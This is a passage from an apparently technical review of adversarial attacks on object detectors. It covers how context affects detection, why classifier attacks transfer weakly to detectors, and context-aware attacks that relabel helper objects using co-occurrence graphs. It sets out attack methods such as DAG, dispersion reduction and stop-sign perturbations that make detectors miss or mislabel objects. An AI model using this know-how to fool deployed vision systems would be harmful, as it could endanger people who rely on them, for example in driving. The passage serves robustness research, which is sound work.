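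The measurements do not fully separate the two causes. The confidence column covers only objects that had a candidate both before and after the swap, so it leaves out the objects most affected. Boxes scoring below 0.01 also count as missing candidates. Since DETR-type detectors always output the same number of boxes, some of their "missing" candidates may be well-placed boxes with very low scores, though the final list of detections is the same either way.

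### Familiar scenes are not always the easiest

The middle row of the table above shows the smallest loss. AP also peaked at moderate compatibility and fell towards both ends. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar scenes, including lighting, scale and arrangement, and that a pasted object violates them. Detectors would have fewer such expectations about a background where the object is neither typical nor unusual.

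Detector performance followed a similar curve on unedited photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues used a scene classifier to assign a scene type to each COCO photograph, then sorted 36,335 objects into fifths by their compatibility with that scene type. All five detectors did best in the middle fifth. Compared with that fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth, and detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects. In the most compatible fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower and detectors missed 8% to 23% more objects.

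Pasting cannot have caused this pattern, but something other than context might have, because each fifth contains different objects, which may also differ in class, size and crowding. For example, kitchens are highly compatible with forks and knives, which are small and hard to detect anywhere. The explanation about broken expectations is also less convincing for objects photographed where they belong. The cause of the drop for compatible scenes is therefore still unclear, but the drop is a reason not to assume that more typical surroundings always help a detector.

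### Removing the context altogether

Replacing a background removes familiar surroundings and adds unfamiliar ones, so a plain background comes closer to testing the removal alone. When Zlotnikov and colleagues kept all the objects in a photograph but replaced everything else with a solid colour, missed objects rose by only 13% on average, and YOLO26M missed slightly fewer. The average increase was 32% with blurry noise. It was 46% with natural scenes in the test on 4,952 photographs, though that test scored one object per photograph rather than all of them. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that conflicting surroundings do more harm than empty ones.

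Borji and Iranmanesh (2019), in *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, had already found that detectors cope well without a background. With all objects kept and the background removed, Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO fell only from 36.4 to 35.9, and FCOS's rose from 42.8 to 43.6. With a single object on white, AP dropped to 31.1 for Faster R-CNN and 34.5 for FCOS. This further drop does not measure only how much the other objects help, because some of the detectors, including Faster R-CNN, also put too many boxes around the lone objects, which lowers AP as well.

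Averages hide a large difference between small and large objects. On white backgrounds, Faster R-CNN's AP for small objects fell from 21.5 to 7.5, while its AP for large objects rose from 46.6 to 49.9. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, found a similar difference when they used features from ten backbones to retrieve objects of the same class from a database, first with the full image and then with everything outside the object painted grey. The backbones kept 28% to 67% of their accuracy overall, with an average of 80% for the largest third of objects but only 20% for the smallest third. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network without attention, lost 34% of its accuracy, so this reliance on context does not require attention.

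A blank background also affects an object's features. When retrieval failed, Meivar and Avidan found that the object's features had become slightly more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own class. The grey fill had affected these features even though the experimenters took them only from the object's area. Experiments with blank backgrounds therefore also measure the effect of an unusual new context.

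Reliance on context also varies by class. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, blacked out everything outside an object's box and restored the surroundings step by step. Without context, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 61% for bottles but rose by 2% for sinks. Overall accuracy peaked with 100 pixels of surroundings on each side and declined slightly beyond that, so the most useful context was nearby. YOLOv3 did 4.7% better with the object blacked out than with its surroundings blacked out. The black box still showed the object's size and proportions, so YOLOv3 could also have used these clues.

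### Changing the other objects

There is much less evidence that one object affects the prediction for another. On ContextShift's photographs with several objects, swapping the background increased missed objects by 24% to 72%, but the benchmark does not vary the other objects independently of the background. The smaller rise might suggest that the other objects reduce the effect of an unfamiliar scene, but it could equally come from the different photographs and the wider range of classes. Zlotnikov and colleagues leave relations between objects to future work.

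Nemes and Jordan (2018) ran the most direct test in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*. They painted every object of one class grey and measured AP for each of the other classes, repeating this for all 80 COCO classes with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. When they greyed out people, Faster R-CNN kept only 35% of its AP for snowboards, 49% for toothbrushes and 71% for skis. When they greyed out dining tables, it kept 77% of its AP for knives. AP hardly changed for most of the classes that the detectors recognised best, such as bears, zebras and buses, whichever other class was greyed out. Nemes and Jordan conclude that detectors usually do not depend strongly on particular accompanying classes.

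Where such dependence exists, it mostly involves people. Of the 15 classes for which Faster R-CNN depended most on another class, 13 depended on "person" and two on "dining table". People usually hold, wear or ride these objects, so greying out the person also changes the pixels right next to the object. The test therefore provides little evidence of influence between distant objects. Largely the same classes depended on context in both detectors, which Nemes and Jordan take as a sign that the dependence comes from the dataset. If they are right, an attack that exploits it might work on several detectors trained on the same data.

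Adding an object can also disturb detection. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around, a procedure they call object transplanting. When the elephant was in some positions, the detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, missed it or labelled it a chair. The detector also made errors on objects that the elephant did not touch, missing a cup and a book it had previously detected and relabelling a chair as a couch.

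To measure how common this is, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detections of the original objects before and after. With a fairly loose matching criterion, the detections changed in 20.6% of positions. This fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections. Most of the changes therefore occurred because the pasted object covered other objects, and only a small share occurred at a distance.

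Even that part need not involve context. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that hiding one detection can change which other boxes survive non-maximum suppression, and these changes could spread across the image. The unnatural edges of pasted objects are another possible cause. In a small test on seal photographs in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), replacing one seal with generated ice sometimes raised the detector's confidence in a neighbouring seal, which could also reflect either context or competition between boxes.

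In *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) calculated how much a detector could gain from perfect knowledge of the other objects in the image. Suppose ten detections of a hot dog all have a confidence near 0.6, and five are right. Confidence alone cannot separate the right detections from the wrong ones. If four of the right ones but only one of the wrong ones come from images with a person and a second hot dog, ranking those five first gives a precision of 80% among them. Barnea and Ben-Shahar grouped detections by confidence and by whether such a relation held, then ranked the groups by their ratio of right to wrong detections. For each class, they searched for the relation with the largest possible gain.

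For Faster R-CNN on COCO, context could add at most 5.5 AP points for suitcases and 4.7 for hot dogs, but only 1.6 for cats and 1.5 for zebras. For 70% of classes, the best relation was whether certain objects appeared anywhere in the image. Under a stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, most gains shrank almost to the level that random information produced, because context was little help in distinguishing well-placed boxes from badly placed ones. Context helped most in identifying confusions between classes, the kind of error that a wrong-label attack tries to cause.

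These limits apply to information added after detection. If the possible gain is small, the other objects may be uninformative, or the detector may already use them through its features, as Hu and colleagues suspected. So the results cannot show how strongly a detector already depends on other objects.

In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) later tried to measure this dependence with ordinary photographs. They trained a YOLOv8 model to detect emergency vehicles and tested it on four sets of 43 images. The model found 63% of the vehicles in the ordinary set, 83% in images with buildings, 56% in images with people and 66% in images with both. This is weak evidence because each set contained different photographs, and those with buildings may have shown the vehicles more clearly. With only 43 images per set, chance could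 also account for much of the difference.

### Missed objects and changed labels

Detectors usually miss an object in an unfamiliar setting instead of giving it another label, which Zlotnikov and colleagues describe as suppression rather than confusion. A changed label would count as both a missed object and a false detection, but false detections fell. The cleaner backgrounds probably lowered that count anyway, so some labels could still have changed. The definition of a candidate does not resolve this because it specifies overlap and score but not label.

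The transplanting experiment is consistent with this. When Rosenfeld and colleagues ignored labels and compared only boxes, the share of positions with changed detections fell from 20.6% to 15.9%. So in about three-quarters of the affected positions, the boxes themselves had changed.

Context can sometimes change the label a network predicts. Kayhan and van Gemert built a toy dataset in which small networks had to tell pullovers from shirts in one corner of an image, with other clothing in the other three corners. During training, one set of items always accompanied pullovers and another always accompanied shirts. Swapping the two sets at test time cut accuracy from 99.7% to 1.8% for a network that cropped its feature map, as Faster R-CNN does, and from 100% to 0% for one that used the whole image. A network that received only the cropped object stayed at 87.9%.

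This is a clear case of other objects overriding an object's own appearance, but the conditions were extreme. The networks had to choose between two classes, with no option to leave the object undetected, and context predicted the class perfectly during training. When the usual companion objects appeared 75% of the time, they raised the whole-image network's accuracy only from 86.9% to 90.4%. Kayhan and van Gemert did not test swapped companion objects at the 75% level, which would be closer to ordinary photographs.

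In a single example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the bounding box did not correct the label, but also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside it did. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". Pixels that were not part of the cat therefore affected the label from both inside and outside the box. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, suggest that pooling mixes foreground and background features in this way, and propose pooling them separately.

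Removing an object's surroundings can also change its backbone features enough to suggest another class. In Meivar and Avidan's retrieval tests, a frisbee without its surroundings matched a cake, and a pair of scissors matched a mobile phone. However, retrieval always returns the nearest match, so every failure appears as a wrong class, while a detector with the same weakened features can output no detection at all.

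An attacker may want a detector to label a car on a road as a boat. If unfamiliar surroundings make a detector less likely to detect real objects, they may also make it less likely to report a false boat, which would help explain why changing one label is difficult. Relabelling the other cars as boats would still leave the road visible, and the strongest recent evidence that detectors rely on context concerns backgrounds like roads.

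## Why attacks designed for classifiers lose strength on detectors

The claim that classifier attacks do poorly on detectors rests on two different experiments. The first tests how much classifiers and detectors have in common, by perturbing an image until a classifier mislabels it and then showing that image to a detector. The second takes an attack method developed for classifiers, such as PGD, runs it with gradients from a surrogate detector, and tries the result on another detector, which tests how much the two detectors have in common. The results differ, and neither experiment supports the unqualified claim that such attacks fail.

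### Showing a detector images made to fool a classifier

The earliest direct test used physical stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues had altered so that road-sign classifiers misread them, either by covering a sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign or by placing stickers on it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Evtimov and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because Lu, Sibai and colleagues considered the effect too strong to need significance tests.

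Evtimov's classifiers received a close crop of each sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A detector has to draw its own box, which is rarely centred on the object, so the adversarial pattern reaches its classification layers shifted and rescaled. Each YOLO prediction also uses at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker may have to alter more pixels. The crop also removed the sign's surroundings, which YOLO can use. This last reason is an early version of the context explanation, but Lu, Sibai and colleagues considered the value of the surroundings unsettled and did not test any of these reasons separately. The two classifiers were also poor surrogates for a general-purpose detector, because both were trained on road-sign datasets and one had only three convolutional layers.

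*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also found that perturbations of this kind did not carry over to detectors. It then adapted the algorithm to detectors, causing them to miss real stop signs and report signs that were not there.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had already fooled a detector by attacking it directly. On a single photograph, a slight change to the whole image made Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign, and a slight change to the sign alone made it report a vase. To find a pattern that would work across distances and angles, they took the highest stop-sign score of any box in each of a set of frames from 12 videos, and lowered the average of these scores. The resulting patterns were large and obvious, but they also fooled YOLO, whose gradients the attack had not used. Detectors are therefore not immune to adversarial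 attacks, so immunity cannot explain why the signs made for classifiers failed.

Digital perturbations made on large general-purpose classifiers do much better. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, computed perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers and tested them on five detectors with a perturbation budget of 16. Their own method, dispersion reduction, uses no label. It flattens the feature map of one intermediate layer k of the classifier by solving

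$$\min_{x'} \ \mathrm{std}\big(F_k(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where F_k(x′) is the feature map for the perturbed image and std is the standard deviation of its values. Each step runs the image through the classifier as far as layer k, computes the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to the pixels, moves the pixels to lower it and clips the result to the budget.

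Suppose four features have the values 6, 1, 1 and 0, and a later layer computes a dog score by subtracting the last from the first, which gives 6. The mean is 2. If the attack moves every feature halfway to the mean, the values become 4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and the dog score falls to 3. In general, the score falls in proportion to the covariance between the features and the weights applied to them. That covariance is high whenever the later layer responds strongly to the pattern it recognises, in a classifier or a detector. Attacking middle layers worked best, probably because the perturbation budget limits how far the attack can flatten early layers, while late layers have little spread to remove.

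The table shows each detector's mAP on 1,000 attacked COCO photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Both methods took 100 steps.

| Surrogate classifier | Attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PGD | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| VGG-16 | Dispersion reduction | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Inception-v3 | PGD | 35.3 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |
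| Inception-v3 | Dispersion reduction | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-152 | PGD | 28.8 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-152 | Dispersion reduction | 22.7 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Ordinary PGD on VGG-16 left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 4.9. A weaker version of PGD, with 20 smaller steps on Inception-v3, left it at 27.0, so its unattacked score was presumably at least that high. If so, the stronger attack removed at least four-fifths of that score without using a detector. The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the choice of method. On Faster R-CNN, dispersion reduction from Inception-v3 did less damage than ordinary PGD from VGG-16.

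Running the attack for more steps also helped. Lu, Jia and colleagues tried 20, 100 and 500 steps and saw no sign of the overfitting that makes attacks with many steps on one classifier transfer poorly to others.

A smaller test on Google's commercial image services used 100 ImageNet photographs, with Google's output on the clean images as the reference. Perturbations made on VGG-16 with the momentum method MI-FGSM left the image-labelling service with 41% accuracy and the object detector with an mAP of 42.6 out of 100. Accuracy and mAP are different measures, so the similar scores are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the detector was much harder to disrupt.

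In all these digital results, any damage counts as success. Dispersion reduction cannot aim for a particular wrong label, because its loss removes evidence for whatever is in the picture and contains no target label.

### Running classifier methods on a surrogate detector

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, adapted three classifier attacks to DETR: the one-step FGSM, PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed size limit. All three were untargeted and used only DETR's class predictions, not its boxes. The surrogates were four versions of DETR with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones, and the unrelated black-box detector was a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

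To measure transfer from surrogate n to another model m, they divide the average precision that m loses by the average precision that n loses on the same adversarial images:

$$TR_{m,n} = \frac{AP^m_{clean} - AP^m_{adv(n)}}{AP^n_{clean} - AP^n_{adv(n)}}$$

On COCO, PGD lowered the AP of the surrogate, DETR with a ResNet-50, by 0.325, from 0.420 to 0.095. The same images did slightly more damage to the other three versions of DETR, with transfer rates of 106% to 109%, but the transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 54.8%. The last column below shows the AP that Faster R-CNN lost, calculated by multiplying each transfer rate by the surrogate's loss.

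| Attack on DETR (ResNet-50) | DETR's AP under attack | Transfer rate to Faster R-CNN | AP lost by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.293 | 66.9% | 0.085 |
| PGD | 0.095 | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| C&W | 0.105 | 66.7% | 0.210 |

The last column is evidence against Nazeri and colleagues' conclusion that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN and may therefore suit black-box attacks. FGSM has a high rate because it did little harm to DETR, and it lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by less than half as much as PGD did.

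The formula can also mislead when the two detectors have different clean scores. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, FGSM computed on one version of DETR reached a transfer rate of 105.9% on Faster R-CNN. The attack halved that DETR's AP, from 0.352 to 0.176. Faster R-CNN lost 0.186, but this was only about a third of its clean score of 0.553. The higher transfer rates on KITTI than on COCO may therefore be partly due to Faster R-CNN's high clean score on KITTI.

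For classifiers, a comparable ratio is the attack's success rate on the black-box model divided by its success rate on the surrogate. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 had a ratio of 37% on VGG-16, and adding momentum raised it to 58%. The 54.8% for PGD between DETR and Faster R-CNN falls within that range, despite a smaller perturbation budget (10 rather than 16). However, the detectors shared a ResNet-50 backbone, which favoured transfer, and their ratio is based on loss of AP rather than the share of mislabelled images.

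The newest classifier attacks score far higher than any of these figures. MEF, which searches for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly, fooled VGG-16 on 95.3% of images and the transformer ViT on 68.4%, for ratios of 96% and 69%. Nazeri and colleagues deliberately chose old attacks to show that even these break DETR. Part of the apparent gap between classifiers and detectors therefore comes from comparing recent attacks with older ones.

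### Many candidates have to change together

An attack on a classifier only has to change one prediction, but a detector makes many overlapping predictions for each object, and a single one that keeps the right label can make the attack fail. For example, an attacker might change the label on four of the five candidate boxes around a dog to "bicycle". The detector still reports the dog, because non-maximum suppression runs within each class and the bicycle boxes can't suppress the remaining dog box.

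Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first attacks on detectors, deals with this by including every candidate in the loss. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, give each candidate box t_n a wrong label l′_n alongside its true label l_n, and minimise

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\big]$$

where X is the image and f_c(X, t_n) is the score of class c for that box. A random reshuffling of the classes fixes the wrong labels for each image, so that all the dogs in one photograph might become trains. At every step, DAG finds the candidates that still have their true label, adds up the gradients for those alone, and scales the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5. It stops when no correctly labelled candidate is left, or after 150 steps.

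Faster R-CNN computes its proposals from the image, so perturbing the image also changes the proposals. The detector may classify the new ones correctly even if the attack succeeded on all the old ones. Xie and colleagues therefore kept more overlapping proposals during the attack by raising the IoU threshold for suppression from 0.7 to 0.9. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000, of which DAG attacks those that overlap a real object and score above 0.1 for its class. Almost any box the detector might later propose is then within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked. The attack grew stronger as the proposals became denser, and with the dense set it cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.1 to 5.9.

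An attack that must change every candidate for an object could transfer less often. Suppose a black-box detector produces five candidates for the object, and a transferred perturbation changes each with probability 0.7. If the outcomes were independent, the perturbation would change all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A classifier has only one prediction to change, so an attack with the same 0.7 probability would succeed 70% of the time.

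But the outcomes are correlated, because the candidates overlap, depend on many of the same features, and are all affected by the same perturbation. Xie and colleagues rely on this when they expect errors to spread to neighbouring boxes. Suppose that in 60% of images the black-box detector shares the surrogate's weakness and each candidate changes with probability 0.95, and that in the other 40% the probability is 0.325. Each candidate still changes with an average probability of 0.7, but all five now change in 47% of images. If the five always changed together, the figure would be 70%, and the extra candidates would make the attack no harder.

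The penalty also depends on how a paper defines success. EBAD counts an attack as successful if a box with the target label overlaps the victim object, even if the original label remains. Taken literally, this means one changed candidate is enough, provided its score is high enough for the detector to keep it. With five independent candidates, the chance of at least one change is 99.8%, so the extra candidates would help the attacker under this criterion.

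DAG's transfer results suggest that the backbone matters more than the number of candidates. The transfer-rate formula gives 71% when a perturbation moves between two Faster R-CNN models that share a ZFNet backbone and differ only in their training data. It gives 6% when the perturbation moves from the same surrogate to a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, even though both black-box detectors handle proposals and suppression in the same way.

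In tests by Xie and colleagues, adversarial images transferred better to a detector from a segmentation network with the same backbone than from another detector with a different backbone. The segmentation network was based on VGG; it labels every pixel and has no candidate boxes. Adversarial images made on it lowered the mAP of a VGG-based Faster R-CNN from 68.9 to 56.3. Images made on a ZFNet-based Faster R-CNN lowered it only to 66.6.

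These rates look very low beside the results of Lu, Jia and colleagues, and the small perturbations are a likely reason. DAG stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies every candidate, so it leaves little margin for a model that is less sensitive to the perturbation. Its average change per pixel was less than one unit on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding the perturbations from a ZFNet detector and a VGG detector lowered the mAP of an unseen detector, R-FCN with ResNet-101, from 78.1 to 67.3. Neither perturbation alone lowered it below 72.8.

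### Class, box and objectness losses pull in different directions

In a detector's loss, the class and box terms apply only to candidates matched to real objects, while the objectness term applies to every candidate, including those on background.

An attacker who accepts any error can raise whichever of these losses is easiest to raise. Relabelling an object gives the attacker less freedom, because the class prediction has to move to the target label while the box stays in place and the objectness stays high. One set of pixel changes must do all of this, and the gradients for these goals can have opposite signs. Suppose that lowering a certain pixel value would make the target label more likely, with a gradient of 0.004, while raising it would help keep the objectness high, with a gradient of −0.006. The gradients sum to −0.002. Since the attack uses only the sign of the sum, it raises the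 pixel by a full step and makes the target label slightly less likely.

The attack can balance these demands on the surrogate because it recomputes the gradients at every step, but nothing ensures that the balance holds on another detector. YOLOv3, for example, multiplies objectness by class probability to get the confidence of a detection. If a perturbation gives the target label a probability of 0.8 and keeps the objectness at 0.9, the confidence is 0.72. On a second detector of this type, the same image might also give the target label 0.8 but reduce the objectness to 0.3. The confidence is then 0.24, so a threshold of 0.25 removes the box and the detector misses the object, even though the label changed as planned.

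There is little direct evidence on how much this weakens an attack. Nazeri and colleagues also built an attack for DETR, which starts from C&W and adds the box losses and the losses of DETR's intermediate decoder layers. It damaged the surrogate more than C&W did, lowering its AP to 0.084, but its transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was only 43.5%, against 66.7% for C&W. They attribute the lower transfer rate to losses that have no counterpart in Faster R-CNN. The two attacks also differ in their starting point and in the weight they give to the class term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra losses.

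### Resizing and different implementations

Attacks sometimes fail to transfer even between detectors with the same architecture. TOG is a group of white-box attacks on detectors, with a separate version for each goal. Winter and colleagues tested it on two implementations of YOLOv3, using the VOC 2007 test images. On the implementation that came with the attack, the untargeted version cut mAP from 78.7 to 1.9. On the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software library, it cut mAP only from 75.8 to 59.5.

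About four-fifths of the effect disappeared even though the scenes were the same and the architecture had the same name. Two implementations can differ in their weights, training data and image preprocessing, and the test does not show which of these was responsible. Winter and colleagues point out that early attacks like TOG aimed at white-box success, and they left TOG out of their main benchmark because it transferred so badly.

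AFOG, a more recent attack that computes its perturbations on a transformer detector, gives a clearer case because the model stays the same throughout. AFOG resizes each photograph before attacking it. At that size, the attack reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.2. When Winter and colleagues resized the adversarial images to the photographs' original dimensions, DETR scored 66.6, so changing the image size recovered about 80% of the lost mAP. This happened even though the perturbation was fairly strong, changing pixel values by up to 30.

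Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine patterns. If a perturbation changes four pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8 and −8, halving the resolution averages each pair to zero. A coarser pattern of +8, +8, −8 and −8 survives as +8 and −8. Nothing in an attack favours coarse patterns unless it resizes the image while it runs. Results from Lu, Jia and colleagues fit this account. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 20 steps, MI-FGSM reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 22.8. DIM, which adds random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM, reduced it to 14.2.

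Classifier benchmarks largely avoid this difficulty. Wang and colleagues resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack, so most of the tested models receive the perturbation unchanged. Detectors accept images of many shapes and rescale them by different rules. A fair comparison of classifiers and detectors would have to resize the images in the same way for both.

### Relabelling suffers most

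The versions of TOG use the same surrogate and photographs but have different goals, so their goals can be compared. The last column of the table gives the transfer rate, calculated with the original YOLOv3 implementation as the surrogate and the MMDetection implementation as the black-box detector.

| Goal of the attack | mAP, original implementation (78.7 without attack) | mAP, MMDetection (75.8 without attack) | Share of the loss that carried over |
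|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 1.9 | 59.5 | 21% |
| Invent objects | 37.1 | 68.2 | 18% |
| Make objects vanish | 17.2 | 66.9 | 15% |
| Relabel as the second most probable class | 20.5 | 70.2 | 10% |
| Relabel as the least probable class | 16.4 | 69.7 | 10% |

The relabelling attacks were about as strong as the vanishing attack on the original implementation, but less of their effect transferred. Using mAP as the measure does not explain this, because relabelling an object usually lowers mAP more than making it vanish. mAP also reflects every kind of error, so some of the 10% may come from objects that vanished or took on a label other than the target. In that case, the share that reached the target label is even smaller.

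The main benchmark by Winter and colleagues shows the same ordering on a larger scale. Against YOLOX, which no attack used as a surrogate, the relabelling attacks CAA and EBAD reduced mAP by 11% to 12%, while OSFD reduced it by 70% to 84%. OSFD is designed to cause any error, and it distorts features much as the feature attacks on classifiers do. These attacks differ in method as well as goal, so TOG is the cleaner comparison, though it covers only one architecture.

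Targeted attacks also transfer far worse than untargeted ones between classifiers, even though a classifier makes only one prediction, so no other labelled objects can conflict with it. Much of the difficulty of making a model output a chosen label can therefore arise without the features specific to detectors. An explanation based on those features has to account for the remaining difficulty.

### The context explanation

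The context explanation says that a transferred perturbation may weaken an object's own evidence enough to favour the target label, and still fail because the rest of the scene favours the original one. Odds make the claim precise. Let v be the victim object's true label and t the target label. If the appearance of the object and the appearance of the scene are independent once the label is known, then

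$$\frac{P(t \mid \text{object}, \text{scene})}{P(v \mid \text{object}, \text{scene})} = \frac{P(\text{object} \mid t)}{P(\text{object} \mid v)} \times \frac{P(t \mid \text{scene})}{P(v \mid \text{scene})}$$

The first factor on the right is the local evidence, and the second is the scene's contribution.

Suppose an attacker wants a detector to label a car on a road as a boat, and an object on a road is 50 times as likely to be a car as a boat. The attacker adjusts the perturbation on the surrogate until the local evidence favours "boat" by 400 to 1. The combined odds are 400/50, or 8 to 1, so the probability of "boat" is 89%. The perturbation has a weaker effect on the black-box detector, where the local evidence favours "boat" by only 10 to 1. The combined odds there are 10/50, or 1 to 5, so the probability of "boat" is 17%. In a neutral scene, the same local evidence would have given 91%.

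In this example, differences in features, resizing or losses weaken the perturbation, while the scene increases the amount of local change the attacker needs. Context can therefore turn a moderate loss of strength into complete failure, so it may act together with the rival explanations rather than replace them.

The example also suggests why untargeted attacks transfer better. They can drift towards errors that suit the scene, while a targeted attack has to reach the label the attacker picked. If the perturbation happens to favour "truck" over "car" with local odds of 10:1, and cars are four times as common as trucks on roads, the combined odds are 2.5:1 and "truck" wins with a probability of 71%. An attacker can also try to improve the scene's odds by relabelling helper objects. If getting the detector to label the other cars as boats cut the scene's odds against "boat" from 50:1 to 5:1,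 the same local odds of 10:1 would let "boat" win with a probability of 67%.

This model describes how a detector behaves, not what it computes. No standard detector stores a number for how likely boats are on roads and multiplies it by a separate score for the object. Its features mix evidence from the object and the scene, and a perturbation spread over the whole image can change both at once. The model also leaves out the possibility that the detector reports nothing, a serious omission because detectors in unfamiliar scenes miss objects much more often than they relabel them. When the evidence for "car" and "boat" is nearly balanced, both scores may fall below the confidence threshold.

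If the explanation is right, a target label that suits the scene should transfer better than one that does not. TOG's two relabelling attacks allow a rough check, because one targets the second most probable class and the other targets the least probable. The detector computes these probabilities from the whole image, so the second most probable class should usually fit both the object and its surroundings better. Yet the two attacks lowered the mAP of the MMDetection version of YOLOv3 by nearly the same amount, 5.6 points for the second most probable class and 6.2 for the least probable. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the test is weak because mAP does not measure whether the target label appeared, and with so little transfer a real difference would be hard to see. A better test would hold the victim object and the target label fixed, vary only how well the scene supports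 that label, and count how often the black-box detector predicts it.

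## Changing helper objects along with the victim object

If the rest of a scene makes an object's label harder to change, an attacker should do better by changing other objects too. Cai and colleagues published an attack based on this idea at the AI conference AAAI in 2022. To make a detector label a bird as a dining table, the attack may also try to make it label a second bird as a chair, or report a chair where there is none. They call these extra targets helper objects. The attacker chooses the helper objects' labels using counts of how often classes appear together in ordinary photographs.

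Attacks that change helper objects along with the victim object succeed about 13 percentage points more often on black-box detectors than attacks that relabel the victim object alone. Context's share of that gain is much less certain, because changing the helpers also helps the attack in other ways.

### The three context graphs

Cai and colleagues store context in three graphs. The nodes are object classes, and the edge from class i to class j describes objects of class j in images that also contain class i. The first graph is the co-occurrence matrix. The attacker goes through a labelled dataset and counts G_ij, the number of pairs with one object of class i and one of class j in the same image. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives

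$$p_{ij} = \frac{G_{ij}}{\sum_k G_{ik}}$$

A follow-up by the same group, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022), gives the whole matrix for the VOC 2007 training photographs. The row for "dining table" is below. The entries add up to 99% because of rounding, and the other 13 classes all round to zero.

| Chair | Person | Bottle | Dining table | Potted plant | Sofa | TV monitor |
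|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 34% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The entry p_ij is the share of all pairs involving class i that are pairs with class j. Cai and colleagues describe it as the probability that class j appears in an image, given that class i does. That can't be right, because each row adds up to one, while a photograph of a table can contain both a chair and a person. Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of a table, all with one person, and five of them also have four chairs. There are 20 table–chair pairs and 10 table–person pairs, so the row gives 67% to chairs and 33% to people, even though every photograph contains a person and only half contain a chair.

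This does little harm to the attack, which uses the row only to draw labels, but it favours classes that come in groups. The matrix is also asymmetric. Chairs make up 46% of the row for tables, while tables make up only 13% of the row for chairs, because chairs appear in many more pairs.

The distance graph records the distance between the centres of two objects' boxes. Photographs differ in size, so Cai and colleagues divide each distance by the image's diagonal. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the diagonal is 625 pixels, so a chair 125 pixels from a table adds a value of 0.2. The size graph records the height and width of objects of class j in images that contain class i, also as fractions of the diagonal. Each entry in these two graphs is a distribution of values, whereas each entry in the co-occurrence matrix is a single number.

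### From a target label to an attack plan

An attack plan lists the label that each object should end up with. For an image with m objects, a plan that changes only the victim object is

$$X' = [x'_1, x_2, \dots, x_m]$$

where x′₁ is the target label and the other objects keep their own labels. A context-aware plan is

$$X'_c = [x'_1, x'_2, \dots, x'_n]$$

Here the other labels may change too, and n is larger than m if the attacker invents objects.

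For each helper, the attacker draws a label at random from the target label's row of the co-occurrence matrix. If the target is "dining table", a helper has a 46% chance of becoming a chair and a 34% chance of becoming a person. The draws are independent, so two helpers both become chairs 21% of the time. Helpers may also get labels that rarely appear together. For example, horses and chairs both appear with people, so a plan for the target label "person" could include one of each, although VOC has almost no photographs of a horse with a chair. Cai and colleagues accept this because estimating the probabilities of whole combinations would take far more data.

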